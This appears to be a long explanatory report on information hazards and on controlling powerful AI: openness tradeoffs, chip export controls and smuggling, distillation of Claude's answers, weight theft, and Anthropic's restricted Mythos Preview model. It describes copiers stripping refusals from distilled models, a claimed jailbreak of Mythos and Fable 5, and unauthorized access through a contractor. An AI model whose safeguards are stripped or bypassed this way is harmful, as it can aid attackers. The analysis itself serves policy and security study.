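In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished several ways true information can do harm. Specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, can be dangerous. A general idea can also be dangerous, even without the details needed to carry it out. Drawing attention to information that is already available can add to the danger, because people who might misuse it may not have noticed it or seen its importance.

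The board first recommended only that details of the methods be left out. This would have made the experiments harder to repeat, but anyone who followed the news already knew that a laboratory had made H5N1 spread between mammals. Knowing this would help someone decide whether such a project was worth the money. The board could not have kept that result secret without also failing to warn governments about a natural pandemic. The dispute then drew worldwide attention to the papers, and neither redaction nor full publication could undo that.

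Publication can also show attackers where defences are weak. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes a researcher who in 2003 published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. He acknowledged that the only simple and fully effective remedy was to give up master keys, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. An AI company faces a similar problem if it publishes the requests that get past its model's safeguards before it can block them.

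Whether such a disclosure does more harm than good depends partly on what attackers already know. Shevlane and Dafoe cite work by Shapiro and Siegel on whether governments should publish information that terrorists might use, such as weaknesses in nuclear power plants. The answer depended on how likely attackers were to have the information already, and on whether openness could help the government find and fix more weaknesses.

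### Openness and the race to build AI

Openness can also speed up a developer's rivals. Bostrom (2016) considers this effect in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* and concludes that the case for openness depends on what a developer is open about.

| Subject of openness | Bostrom's conclusion | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Source code and science | Good in the near term, risky in the final stages before very advanced AI | More people benefit from existing work, but rivals draw closer together |
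| Data | Much the same as for source code and science | Developers must also protect privacy, and many data sets are useful for only one application |
| Safety techniques | Clearly good, if little else leaks out with them | Outsiders can help find risks and ways to control them |
| Capabilities and expected progress | Mixed | Society can prepare, but rivals may race harder |
| Goals, values and governance | Generally good | Rivals have more reason to trust one another, and projects with widely shared goals gain support |

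Bostrom's objection to sharing code and science mainly concerns the period just before someone builds AI that matches or far surpasses people. If every developer has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, so more developers will be close behind the leader. Suppose the leader has a working system but needs another six months to add safety controls. In a close race, pausing for that long could mean losing the lead to someone less careful. A developer would face the same problem if a safe system ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one.

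Those examples concern AI that acts against its developers' intentions, but Bostrom makes a related argument about misuse. If a future technology makes attacks cheap and defences very expensive, as engineered microorganisms might, it is safer if fewer people have it. He accepts that openness makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise advanced AI, but he tentatively concludes that closer competition still does more harm than good if the aim is to reduce existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's long-term survival and potential.

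A simple model in Bostrom's paper illustrates how secrecy can increase concentration. Suppose building an advanced AI takes k key ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate of r per year. After y years, a lone researcher has found a given idea with probability p = 1 − e^(−ry). A group of n researchers who share their ideas has found it with probability q = 1 − e^(−rny). The group is therefore (q/p)^k times as likely as the lone researcher to have all k ideas.

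If ry is 0.1 and the group has ten members, it is about 6.6 times as likely to succeed if building the AI takes one idea, and about 290 times as likely if it takes three. If other people have published all the ideas except the last, the advantage falls to 6.6 times. Bostrom says the model is too simple to be realistic, but it shows why small developers have more to lose than large ones when everyone stops publishing.

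But sharing algorithms also makes computing power matter more. Bostrom wrote in 2016 that computing power was fairly widely distributed, so open algorithms would tend to distribute influence according to existing wealth and power. That is less reassuring now that five companies own most of the world's AI compute. Publishing every algorithm would help small developers catch up on ideas, but the systems they could build might still lag far behind.

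A developer could publish freely at first and stop when AI becomes dangerous, since ideas released early would probably have spread by then anyway. But Bostrom argues that if a developer can stop sharing whenever it likes, others have little reason to believe its promise to share the benefits of advanced AI.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Shevlane and Dafoe identify factors for weighing the dangers of publishing a discovery against its use in preventing harm. They do not discuss the H5N1 papers, but these factors help explain why publishing a software flaw is easier to defend than publishing the bird flu result.

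One factor is whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from one another. This is fairly likely for a software flaw, because new flaws keep appearing and finding one is usually easier than making a scientific discovery. Measured rates of rediscovery vary widely, though. It is less clear whether attackers would have reached the bird flu result. Two teams reached it independently using well-known techniques, so a state with good virologists might have done the same, but most other potential attackers probably could not have.

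Scientists often add that another laboratory will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe do not accept this excuse, because every laboratory could use it. They think researchers should ask what rule they would want the whole field to follow.

Attackers must also be able to understand and apply what they read. They need very little skill to use finished exploit code, but they can't use a flu paper without a laboratory and people who know how to work in it. Like the buyers of Khan's centrifuge drawings, they might lack practical knowledge that the authors never wrote down. The bird flu papers look safer than a published exploit on this factor. The board's 12-to-6 split was largely over how much of what an attacker needed was in Fouchier's paper.

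Publication helps attackers most if they are skilled enough to use a discovery but not to make it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability a "Goldilocks zone". For the bird flu result, this zone might include a trained virologist with a grudge, or a government laboratory with less experience of influenza than Fouchier's. The scientist whom the Department of Justice blamed for the anthrax letters had similar training and access, though with a different pathogen.

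Publication can also help defenders. They may already know about the problem, or publication may bring in more people to work on it, but neither helps much without a good remedy. A software maker can often write a fix within weeks, and the fix removes the flaw completely. Health officials could use the bird flu result to improve surveillance and choose vaccines, but could not remove people's vulnerability to the virus. The board's dissenters doubted that even these benefits would come soon.

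A remedy must then reach the people who need it. Software companies can send fixes over the internet, and a website's owner can protect every visitor at once, but some people install fixes late, as WannaCry's victims did. Vaccines take much longer to make and distribute, and countries with weak health services may get them last. A pandemic could also kill far more people than most software flaws, so a mistake about whether to publish matters more.

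Together, these factors usually favour telling a software maker about a flaw and publishing it once a fix is ready, but they give no clear answer for the bird flu papers. Publication was easiest to defend if the majority was right that the papers fell well short of a recipe. If the dissenters were right, publication risked a catastrophe for a modest benefit to health officials.

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote for AI researchers, many of whom had borrowed their ideas about publication from computer security. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a model that wrote plausible text, because people might use it to mass-produce fake news or product reviews. Two master's students at Brown University made and released their own copy to show that withholding the model was futile. Other researchers published similar models, arguing that defenders needed to study them.

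That reasoning works less well when the weakness is in society rather than in software. Criminals had already used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone, and a software update can't stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Automatic detection helps only partly, because attackers can test their output against a detector and keep what gets through. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would help misuse more than prevent it in a significant fraction of cases, and that this would happen more often than it does with publishing software flaws.

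The older reasoning still partly applies to software flaws that AI finds, because the model's developer can tell the software's maker and wait for a fix. If a model gives useful advice on making a pathogen more dangerous, nobody can issue a fix for human biology, so the developer has a stronger reason to keep the model's answers private. A single rule for publishing dangerous findings about AI would be wrong in one of these cases.

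### What withholding costs

Keeping a result from attackers usually means keeping it from some defenders too. In 2012 those defenders included health officials in countries where H5N1 was circulating, who had the most immediate use for the details. Both sides of the board agreed on the need for a system to give such people controlled access. It would have reduced the conflict between safety and public health, but someone would have had to choose the recipients, and any recipient could have leaked the papers or had them stolen. Confidential reporting to regulators is a similar compromise for AI.

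Withholding also makes it harder for reviewers to correct mistakes. The board judged the papers too dangerous in December but acceptable in March, after the teams had explained their data. If the majority was right the second time, it had overestimated the danger because it knew too little. Outsiders with only a redacted paper would have been even less able to notice the error.

Bostrom thinks outside reviewers are especially valuable for safety because developers get frequent feedback on what their AI can do but much less on whether it is safe, so wishful thinking about safety can last longer. He compares this with the bird flu dispute, in which epidemiologists questioned the wisdom of experiments that flu researchers wanted to continue. Shevlane and Dafoe likewise warn that if AI developers stop publishing, the public may no longer be able to see what happens inside their laboratories.

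The transparency index found that AI developers often publish test results without enough detail for anyone to repeat the tests. This practice resembles the board's first recommendation. Leaving out the questions and answers may be justified when a test measures whether a model can help make a weapon. But the omission also lets a company understate a danger or exaggerate its model's abilities, and outsiders can't tell whether the company is protecting the public or itself. Independent testers with access to the full results could check them without publishing the dangerous parts.

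The US government's policy of July 2026 does not prohibit funding for biological research just because the research uses AI. The White House will instead convene officials from several agencies to monitor developments where AI and biology meet, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). Wain-Hobson reads the policy as generally allowing work that stays entirely on a computer and prohibiting it once it produces a dangerous biological agent. A researcher could therefore still publish a dangerous design that nobody has yet made, and the decision to withhold it would rest largely with the researcher and the journal, much as it did in 2011.

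## Smuggled chips and copied models

Withholding AI chips and models, like withholding a dangerous design, protects people only until someone else copies them or works out how to make them. American export rules restrict sales of advanced chips to China, and the leading American developers don't let anyone download their best models. But buyers in China have probably obtained hundreds of thousands of restricted chips, and Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers of copying its models' abilities.

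### What the United States restricts

The US government first limited exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later it tightened the limits and extended them to Chinese-headquartered companies abroad. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing scheme called the AI Diffusion Rule, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. Companies in countries such as Singapore could therefore keep buying the chips without a licence, according to HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed*.

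That changed on 19 November 2026, when a new rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security took effect. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is American or has an American parent company. The rule also restricts renting out chips to Chinese companies. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it formally rescinds most of the Diffusion Rule, including the export-control category for AI model weights. The government had never enforced that category.

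Chinese companies can still buy some advanced chips legally. In December 2025 President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell them the H200, a chip from the generation before its best, with a 25% fee for the government. Since January 2026 the Commerce Department has considered applications case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026).

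A congressional committee published the licensing figures in November. The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that between December 2025 and May 2026 companies asked to ship 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China, and the department approved 879,000. Few of these seem to have arrived, since an official told the committee in July that shipments had begun but were very few, and Nvidia says it has since stopped sending H200s to China.

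### Front companies and false paperwork

In US prosecutions for chip smuggling, the stated buyer is usually a company outside China with a plausible reason to want the chips. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) finds the same features across five prosecutions, including companies that appeared legitimate, stops in Southeast Asia and relabelled goods.

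In October 2026, prosecutors charged the owner of a California computer company with smuggling servers worth $300 million. They allege that he and others sent the servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore, where buyers did not need a licence at the time, and gave the manufacturers false documents about where the servers were going, according to The Straits Times' *Man charged by US with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China*.

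The largest case involves people associated with Super Micro, an American server maker. Prosecutors allege they sold about $2.5 billion of servers to a company that passed most of them on to China, and that conspirators put genuine labels on dummy servers to fool compliance officers. A co-founder of Super Micro has pleaded not guilty. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* identifies the buyer as a Bangkok company. US officials say Nvidia should have noticed that the company lacked the 100 megawatts of data centre space that so many servers needed. Nvidia objects that a start-up in a friendly country may reasonably buy servers first and use them to raise money for the data centre.

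Allegations about a third company, the Singapore cloud provider Megaspeed, are based on chips that are unaccounted for. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The US government put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist in November 2026, after investigating for more than two years whether it had diverted chips to China. Nvidia says it stopped selling to the company in June 2025.

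These methods resemble the Khan network's, but a smuggled server is ready to use when it arrives, unlike a shipment of centrifuge parts.

### How many chips got through

In October 2023 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research organisation, could find little information about chip smuggling. Its best guess was that hundreds of controlled chips, or plausibly the low thousands, would reach China that year (CNAS, 2023). According to CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000.

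Grunewald and Fist multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each sold. Journalists had found between 70 and 100 sellers advertising restricted chips in China, some with a few dozen chips and others with orders in the thousands. Epoch's researchers later borrowed inputs from this model of 38 to 150 sellers, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. As a rough check, multiplying the midpoints of those ranges on a logarithmic scale, about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips each, gives about 118,000 chips a year. The result depends heavily on sales per seller, since the top of that range is 59 times the bottom.

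Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) extends the estimate to the end of 2025 and adds a second method. The researchers listed publicly alleged cases of missing or diverted chips, discounted them for false or exaggerated claims, and scaled up the total to account for undetected smuggling. They combined the resulting median of 530,000 H100-equivalents with the 700,000 from the count of sellers.

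| Estimate | Period | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000–800,000 |
| ChinaTalk, a newsletter | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million |

The agreement between these estimates is limited evidence that they are right, because they partly rely on the same work. ChinaTalk's analyst started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch's researchers used the CNAS method for half of their estimate. The other half relies on a list of allegations in which two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for about 89% of the computing power. Most of those chips have not led to a conviction. The Super Micro indictment alleges that most of the $2.5 billion of servers were diverted to China, but it specifically identifies only $510 million worth, about a fifth,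 as having arrived there. Epoch's researchers had no data on what share of smuggling is detected, so they assumed about a quarter, partly because that is roughly the detection rate for tax evasion.

If the median estimate is right, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI compute at the end of 2025 and 3% of the world's. China then had about two million H100-equivalents in total, not much more than the 1.7 million that OpenAI alone was using. Smuggling on this scale could supply a serious developer (Epoch's researchers compare the smuggled total with what xAI had at the time), but it does not bring China close to the United States.

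No single buyer is known to have anything like that amount. One broker described arranging a $120 million order for a maker of electrical appliances. Buying a smuggled chip also isn't misuse in the sense used here, and most buyers presumably want to train or run ordinary commercial AI. The estimates are relevant because they show how many chips can reach owners the exporting government did not choose and cannot supervise.

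### Renting chips abroad

Until late 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy the best chips could usually rent them. Data centres in Malaysia, Singapore and neighbouring countries bought the chips and sold computing time over the internet. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Commerce Department had advised that the export rules did not cover this kind of service because the provider shipped nothing to the customer.

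The November rule restricts the supply of chips to data centres anywhere abroad that serve companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Russia, Iran or another country under an American arms embargo. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide these companies with more than a set amount of computing power, equivalent to about 758 H100s according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The supplier must find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns them. If the data centre refuses to say, the supplier is presumed to know that the centre will exceed the limit, unless the supplier can resolve the doubt. Data centres already exceeding the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

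The department also claims that most of this was already illegal. It says a 2023 rule barred exports of chips "for" a Chinese company, and that this included chips that served such a company. Lawyers at Morrison Foerster call the department's assertions about past deals contestable. Lawyers at WilmerHale point out that the department had backed a bill to give it this power, which suggests the department was not sure it already had the power.

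The rule exempts rentals for systems that recommend products or posts, and it does not cover data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have never been exported. Chinese-owned firms have bought advanced Nvidia chips in the United States, and some then leased or sold them to companies in Southeast Asia, according to a CBS News investigation described in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026).

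Misuse is easier to stop on a rented chip than on a smuggled one, because the owner of a rented chip knows who is paying for it and can switch it off, and a government can order the owner to do so. Nobody outside China has that power over a smuggled chip.

### Do controls slow buyers down or hide them?

One view is that export controls slow down anyone who wants large amounts of compute without permission, and the licensing figures support it. Companies asked to ship 3.4 million chips to China in six months, and the department had approved about a quarter of them. The remaining 2.5 million are several times the number that smugglers are thought to have moved in two years, although applicants may have asked for more than they needed. Smuggled servers can also cost 1.5 to 2 times the normal price. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts the Chinese share of the world's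 legally acquired compute at just over 5% and falling.

Others argue that controls push buyers into hidden channels. The Financial Times found that more than $1 billion of AI chips were smuggled into China in about three months after the United States restricted the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules. Epoch's estimate of smuggled compute tripled between 2024 and 2025. Much of that increase came from more powerful chips, since the estimated number of chips rose by only two-thirds. Controls also give Chinese companies a reason to buy at home, and Huawei has overtaken Nvidia, at least nominally, as the leading source of AI compute in China. *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, from CSIS, another Washington research organisation, concludes that evasion is probably more common than people suspect.

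Both views are probably right, because one concerns how much compute buyers get and the other how much of it outsiders can see. Controls have kept far more chips out of China than smugglers have brought in. But the United States knows less about smuggled chips than it would about chips sold legally, and it will know less about Chinese companies' computing needs if they stop renting abroad. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review note that there was little reason to divert chips while renting them seemed legal. The new rule removes that alternative, so smuggling may increase even if China's total compute does not.

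Which effect matters more depends on how much compute serious misuse needs. Controls make such misuse much harder if it takes hundreds of thousands of chips, but they offer little protection if a few hundred are enough, since individual sellers in China have handled orders of that size.

### Would anyone notice a large undeclared data centre?

Researchers who have studied how states could verify an agreement on AI mostly expect that someone would notice a very large data centre. The chips that Epoch's researchers think were smuggled by the end of 2025 would together draw about 860 megawatts, or somewhat less if many are newer and more efficient. Satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, so they would probably detect one that held all these chips.

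It is much easier to spot a data centre than to learn which chips it holds or what they are used for. Bloomberg reporters found that operators in western China were building dozens of data centres with room for 115,000 restricted Nvidia processors, but the construction didn't show how many of the processors would arrive or who would use them. Satellites can't help with the new limit on rental either, because 758 H100s draw only about one megawatt. Officials will have to rely on records from suppliers and data centres.

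Such records can reveal missing chips, as in the case of Megaspeed's 50,000 processors. Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose the chips they import and the power they use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Inspectors could compare the two figures, since chips that draw no power are probably somewhere else. Nvidia offers customers optional software that can indicate which country a chip is in, but opposes a bill that would make such checks compulsory. CSIS suggests that the United States certify distributors and require them to use approved shipping companies, so that officials can follow chips from the first sale.

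None of this has been tested against a state determined to hide a large project on its own territory. Smugglers had to get chips out of a monitored supply chain, but they had little need to hide once the chips were in China, where selling them is legal. The smuggling cases are therefore better evidence about whether a secret project could get chips than about whether it could stay secret.

### Copying a model by asking it questions

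Someone without enough chips to build a frontier model can try to copy one through distillation. In this method, a developer sends a strong model many carefully chosen requests, collects the answers and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. The developer can also have the strong model score the weaker model's work, then train the weaker model to earn high scores. Developers routinely distil their own large models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

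Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of training their own models on Claude's answers without permission. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It says the three companies got around this by using resellers and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Developer | Exchanges, according to Anthropic | Main targets |
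|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of software tools |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, coding, data analysis and computer use |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, marking answers, and inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |

MiniMax accounts for about four-fifths of the total, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounts for less than 1%. Anthropic says it caught MiniMax while the copying was still going on. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to that model within 24 hours.

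Anthropic's staff linked the accounts to the companies through internet addresses, payment methods and details attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot employees. They say other companies saw the same people on their own platforms. But Anthropic did not publish the logs, so outsiders can't check the count or who was behind the accounts. At least one reseller mixed these requests with those of unrelated customers, and Anthropic does not explain how it separated them. Its post does not include a response from any of the three companies.

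Even if the count is right, it doesn't show how much the copying helped. Anthropic claims that these companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models, but gives no measurement. It competes with all three and has long supported the export controls it says distillation undermines, so it has an interest in the answer. Fortune (2026) also notes that it is hard to distinguish theft from a technique the whole industry uses.

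Anthropic's main argument about misuse is that a copy is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This is plausible, because the copier chooses which answers to train on and can leave out refusals. The copier can't get weapon instructions from a model that refuses to give them, but the skills Anthropic says the companies wanted, such as coding and working through long tasks, can also be used for harm. Anthropic's post reports no tests of whether the copies were more dangerous.

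To copy a model by distillation, someone must be able to send it prompts. Only insiders can distill a model that a developer keeps for internal use, and a developer that limits access to a few partners has far fewer accounts to monitor. This is one of the better arguments for secrecy, although secrecy protects a company's commercial lead as much as it protects the public.

### Stealing the weights

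Someone who steals a model's weights gets the whole model, including abilities that its developer never offered to customers. The thief doesn't need to train anything, and the developer can't cut off access afterwards. Thieves can also steal models that nobody outside the company can query, so keeping a model internal protects it from theft only if the thief doesn't know it exists.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, sets out five security levels for defending models against theft. Each level describes the strongest attacker that a developer should be able to stop.

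| Level | Attacker | Rough resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | Days of work, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional hacker working alone | Weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal group, or an insider | Ten experts for several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | A routine operation by a leading state's intelligence agency | 100 people for a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | A top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000 people for years, up to $1 billion |

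Nevo and colleagues judged that no developer could yet reach the fifth level, and that getting there would take help from governments.

Companies have said little about how secure they are. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said its new security measures aimed to stop most non-state attackers. It excluded states that target the company specifically. It also excluded sophisticated insiders, so the claim falls short of RAND's third level in one important respect. Google DeepMind's safety framework of February 2025 recommends level 2 for models that could greatly help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, and level 4 for a model that could fully automate AI research. These recommendations don't show what level the company has reached.

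Excluding insiders is a serious gap. Peter Williams, who stole exploits from the defence contractor Trenchant, was its general manager. Excluding states matters more for how long control lasts, because the states most likely to want a frontier model are also the best able to steal it, and the companies do not claim they can stop them.

### A lead of a few months

Others can also catch up without taking anything. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best models overall. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that two Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. These delays measure how long an open-weight model takes to match what the best closed model could already do.

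With so short a lag, withholding a model keeps a dangerous ability from other people only briefly. That delay can still help a lot with software flaws. Four months is longer than the 90 days that software makers have traditionally had to fix a reported flaw, so a developer that finds flaws with a new model could get many of them fixed before attackers have an equivalent model. It is also twice as long as WannaCry's victims had to install the fix. The delay helps much less in biology, where there may be no fix to distribute. Once someone publishes the weights of a model with a dangerous ability, nobody can recall them.

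A short lag also weakens the fear that one company will gain a lasting monopoly, but less than it might seem. If open-weight models are always four months behind, the leader always has the strongest model. A company with over a million chips can also run far more copies of its model than a small group can run of a downloaded one on a few hundred chips, even if both models get the same score on a test. Four months might even be too short for safety. Bostrom's imagined leader, which needed six months to add safety controls, would lose its lead before it had finished.

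If leading companies released less, how long the lag lasted would depend partly on whether Anthropic is right about distillation. If rivals rely heavily on copying, keeping the best models internal would slow them down and leave control more concentrated. If they mostly make progress on their own, as Kemp found with most countries that built centrifuges, secrecy would gain the leaders little time. The estimates of the lag can't show which is true, because the leaders were selling access to most of their best models while the open-weight developers were catching up.

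The figures also leave out models that only their developers can use. If a company has an unreleased model several months ahead of anything it sells, the lag behind the best existing model is longer than either estimate, by an amount only the company knows.

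## Claude Mythos Preview, a model restricted to chosen partners

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model so far, and said it did not plan to release the model generally. It gave access only to organisations it had chosen, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had a comparable tool. Access was concentrated, but Anthropic was fairly open about what the model could do. The NSA, by contrast, kept its EternalBlue exploit secret from Microsoft until someone stole it.

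### Why Anthropic held the model back

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) claims that Mythos Preview can outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. In the weeks before the announcement, Anthropic had used it to find thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another flaw was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine.

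Anthropic expected other developers to reach similar abilities before long, including some who might be less careful. It wanted software makers to use the time before that happened, and it wanted better safeguards of its own before selling a model this strong. It planned to test new filters for dangerous requests on a weaker model first.

Project Glasswing, the programme for chosen organisations, began with 11 partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. By June there were about 200 participants, including the US government, according to *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in free use of the model and donated $4 million to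 open-source security groups. The aim, according to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, is to give defenders "a head start".

Anthropic also published a 244-page model card, which describes a model's abilities and risks. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, this was the first it had published for a model it was not selling. Anthropic described some of the flaws that software makers had already fixed, but for many others it published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the text of a report. Once the software's maker has issued a fix, Anthropic can release the report, and anyone can recompute the code to confirm that the report existed in April. Until then, outsiders can't tell whether the flaw is serious or even real. They had some reason to be sceptical, because calling a model too dangerous to sell also advertises it, and Anthropic planned to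 charge participants once their free credits ran out.

### 271 flaws in Firefox

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, provided some of the missing evidence. Its staff used an early version of Mythos Preview to look for flaws in Firefox, and fixed 271 of those it found in Firefox 150, released later in April. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) rates 180 of the 271 as high severity, meaning that a victim could trigger them by normal behaviour such as visiting a web page. It rates 80 as moderate and 11 as low.

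Mozilla's official list for the release credited Claude with only three flaws, which came from earlier reports by Anthropic. Mozilla combines flaws that its own staff find into a few large entries, one of which covered 154 flaws. The low count is therefore weak evidence for the guess in SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* that many of the 271 flaws were minor.

A high-severity flaw in Firefox is not usually enough to take over someone's computer, because the browser runs web pages in a sandbox, a process with few privileges. An attacker generally has to combine several flaws to escape it. Mozilla's staff don't normally build a working attack to check whether a flaw is usable, since they would rather spend the time fixing it. In the model's logs, they also found many failed attempts to escape the sandbox by a route that Mozilla had already closed by changing the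 browser's design.

Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security flaws in a typical month of 2025, 60 to 70 a month in February and March 2026, and 423 in April. Based on Mozilla's breakdown, Mythos Preview accounted for roughly 308 of the April fixes, or about 73%. Mozilla had also changed its method. Its engineers had built a system in which an AI model writes and runs a test for each flaw it suspects, which filters out false alarms, and had run it on many machines at once.

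The Firefox team developed its search system with Claude Opus 4.6, which anyone could buy. An earlier search with that model had already found serious flaws and led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148, according to the Mozilla announcement quoted by Schneier (2026) in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*. Mozilla's figures don't separate the effect of the better model from that of the better system, so some of the 271 flaws might have turned up without special access. Mozilla also said that an elite human researcher could have found any of them, so the advantage was in how many the team could find in a few weeks.

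The flaws still needed repair, and more than 100 people contributed code to that effort. Many open-source projects could not muster that many contributors. Anthropic donated $4 million, which was meant to help such projects cope, but it was offering up to $100 million in credits for using the model.

A US official said Claude Mythos Preview had found vulnerabilities in classified US systems during a government test (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*). The finding is useful to the government, but it may also have made officials more worried about who else could use the model.

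### A private group gets in

On 21 April Bloomberg reported that a small group in a private online chat channel had been using Mythos Preview without permission. According to The Decoder's summary, *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, the group used a contractor's access to reach the model on the day it was announced, and reportedly used it for harmless tasks such as building simple websites. Bloomberg's source claimed that the group could also use several other unreleased Anthropic models.

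Anthropic told reporters that it was "investigating a report claiming unauthorized access" through a supplier's systems, according to eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*. It had found no sign that the access went beyond the supplier or that anyone had compromised Anthropic's own systems. Anthropic does not appear to have published the result, so it is unclear whether the group really had other models or whether Anthropic's staff noticed anything in the two weeks before the story came out.

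The group has a reason to describe its unauthorized use as innocent, so its account deserves some caution. If the account is accurate, nobody was harmed, but a criminal or a foreign intelligence service with the same access would not have told a journalist about it.

The group could send requests to the model but is not known to have copied its weights, so Anthropic could cut off the group's access. That is an important difference from EternalBlue, which nobody could withdraw once the Shadow Brokers had published it. The incident also shows that more people can reach a restricted model than a list of partners suggests, because every partner and supplier has employees and contractors. Adding defenders to the programme means trusting more of these people.

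### The export-control order

On 9 June Anthropic launched two stronger models. Mythos 5 was for selected users, while Fable 5, a weaker version with safeguards against misuse, was for the public. Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick put both under export controls, as CyberScoop reported. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's foreign employees. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply and could not separate foreign users from the rest in that time, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic's Mythos Still Accessible to Early Users Despite US Shutdown Order*. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for everyone.

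The stated reason was national security, but Anthropic says Lutnick's letter gave no details. In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), an unnamed administration official said another company had claimed it could jailbreak Mythos, meaning get past the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests. The administration had asked Anthropic to pause the release, and Anthropic had not done so. The official wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks.

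Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) attributes the warnings to Amazon and other companies. Amazon's cloud business was a Glasswing partner and one of Anthropic's main suppliers of computing power. Semafor reports a separate concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company.

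Anthropic disputed the danger. It said the technique it had seen essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix the flaws in it. A demonstration of the technique had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. Anthropic had a commercial interest in defending its product, and outsiders could not compare its account with the government's evidence. Either way, the technique would be hard to block, because defenders need to make the same request.

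The government's choice of legal tool made the dispute harder to follow. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says the order most likely relied on a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs an export licence. The department has regularly sent such letters about chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but a ban covering every foreigner was unprecedented. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls it the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model.

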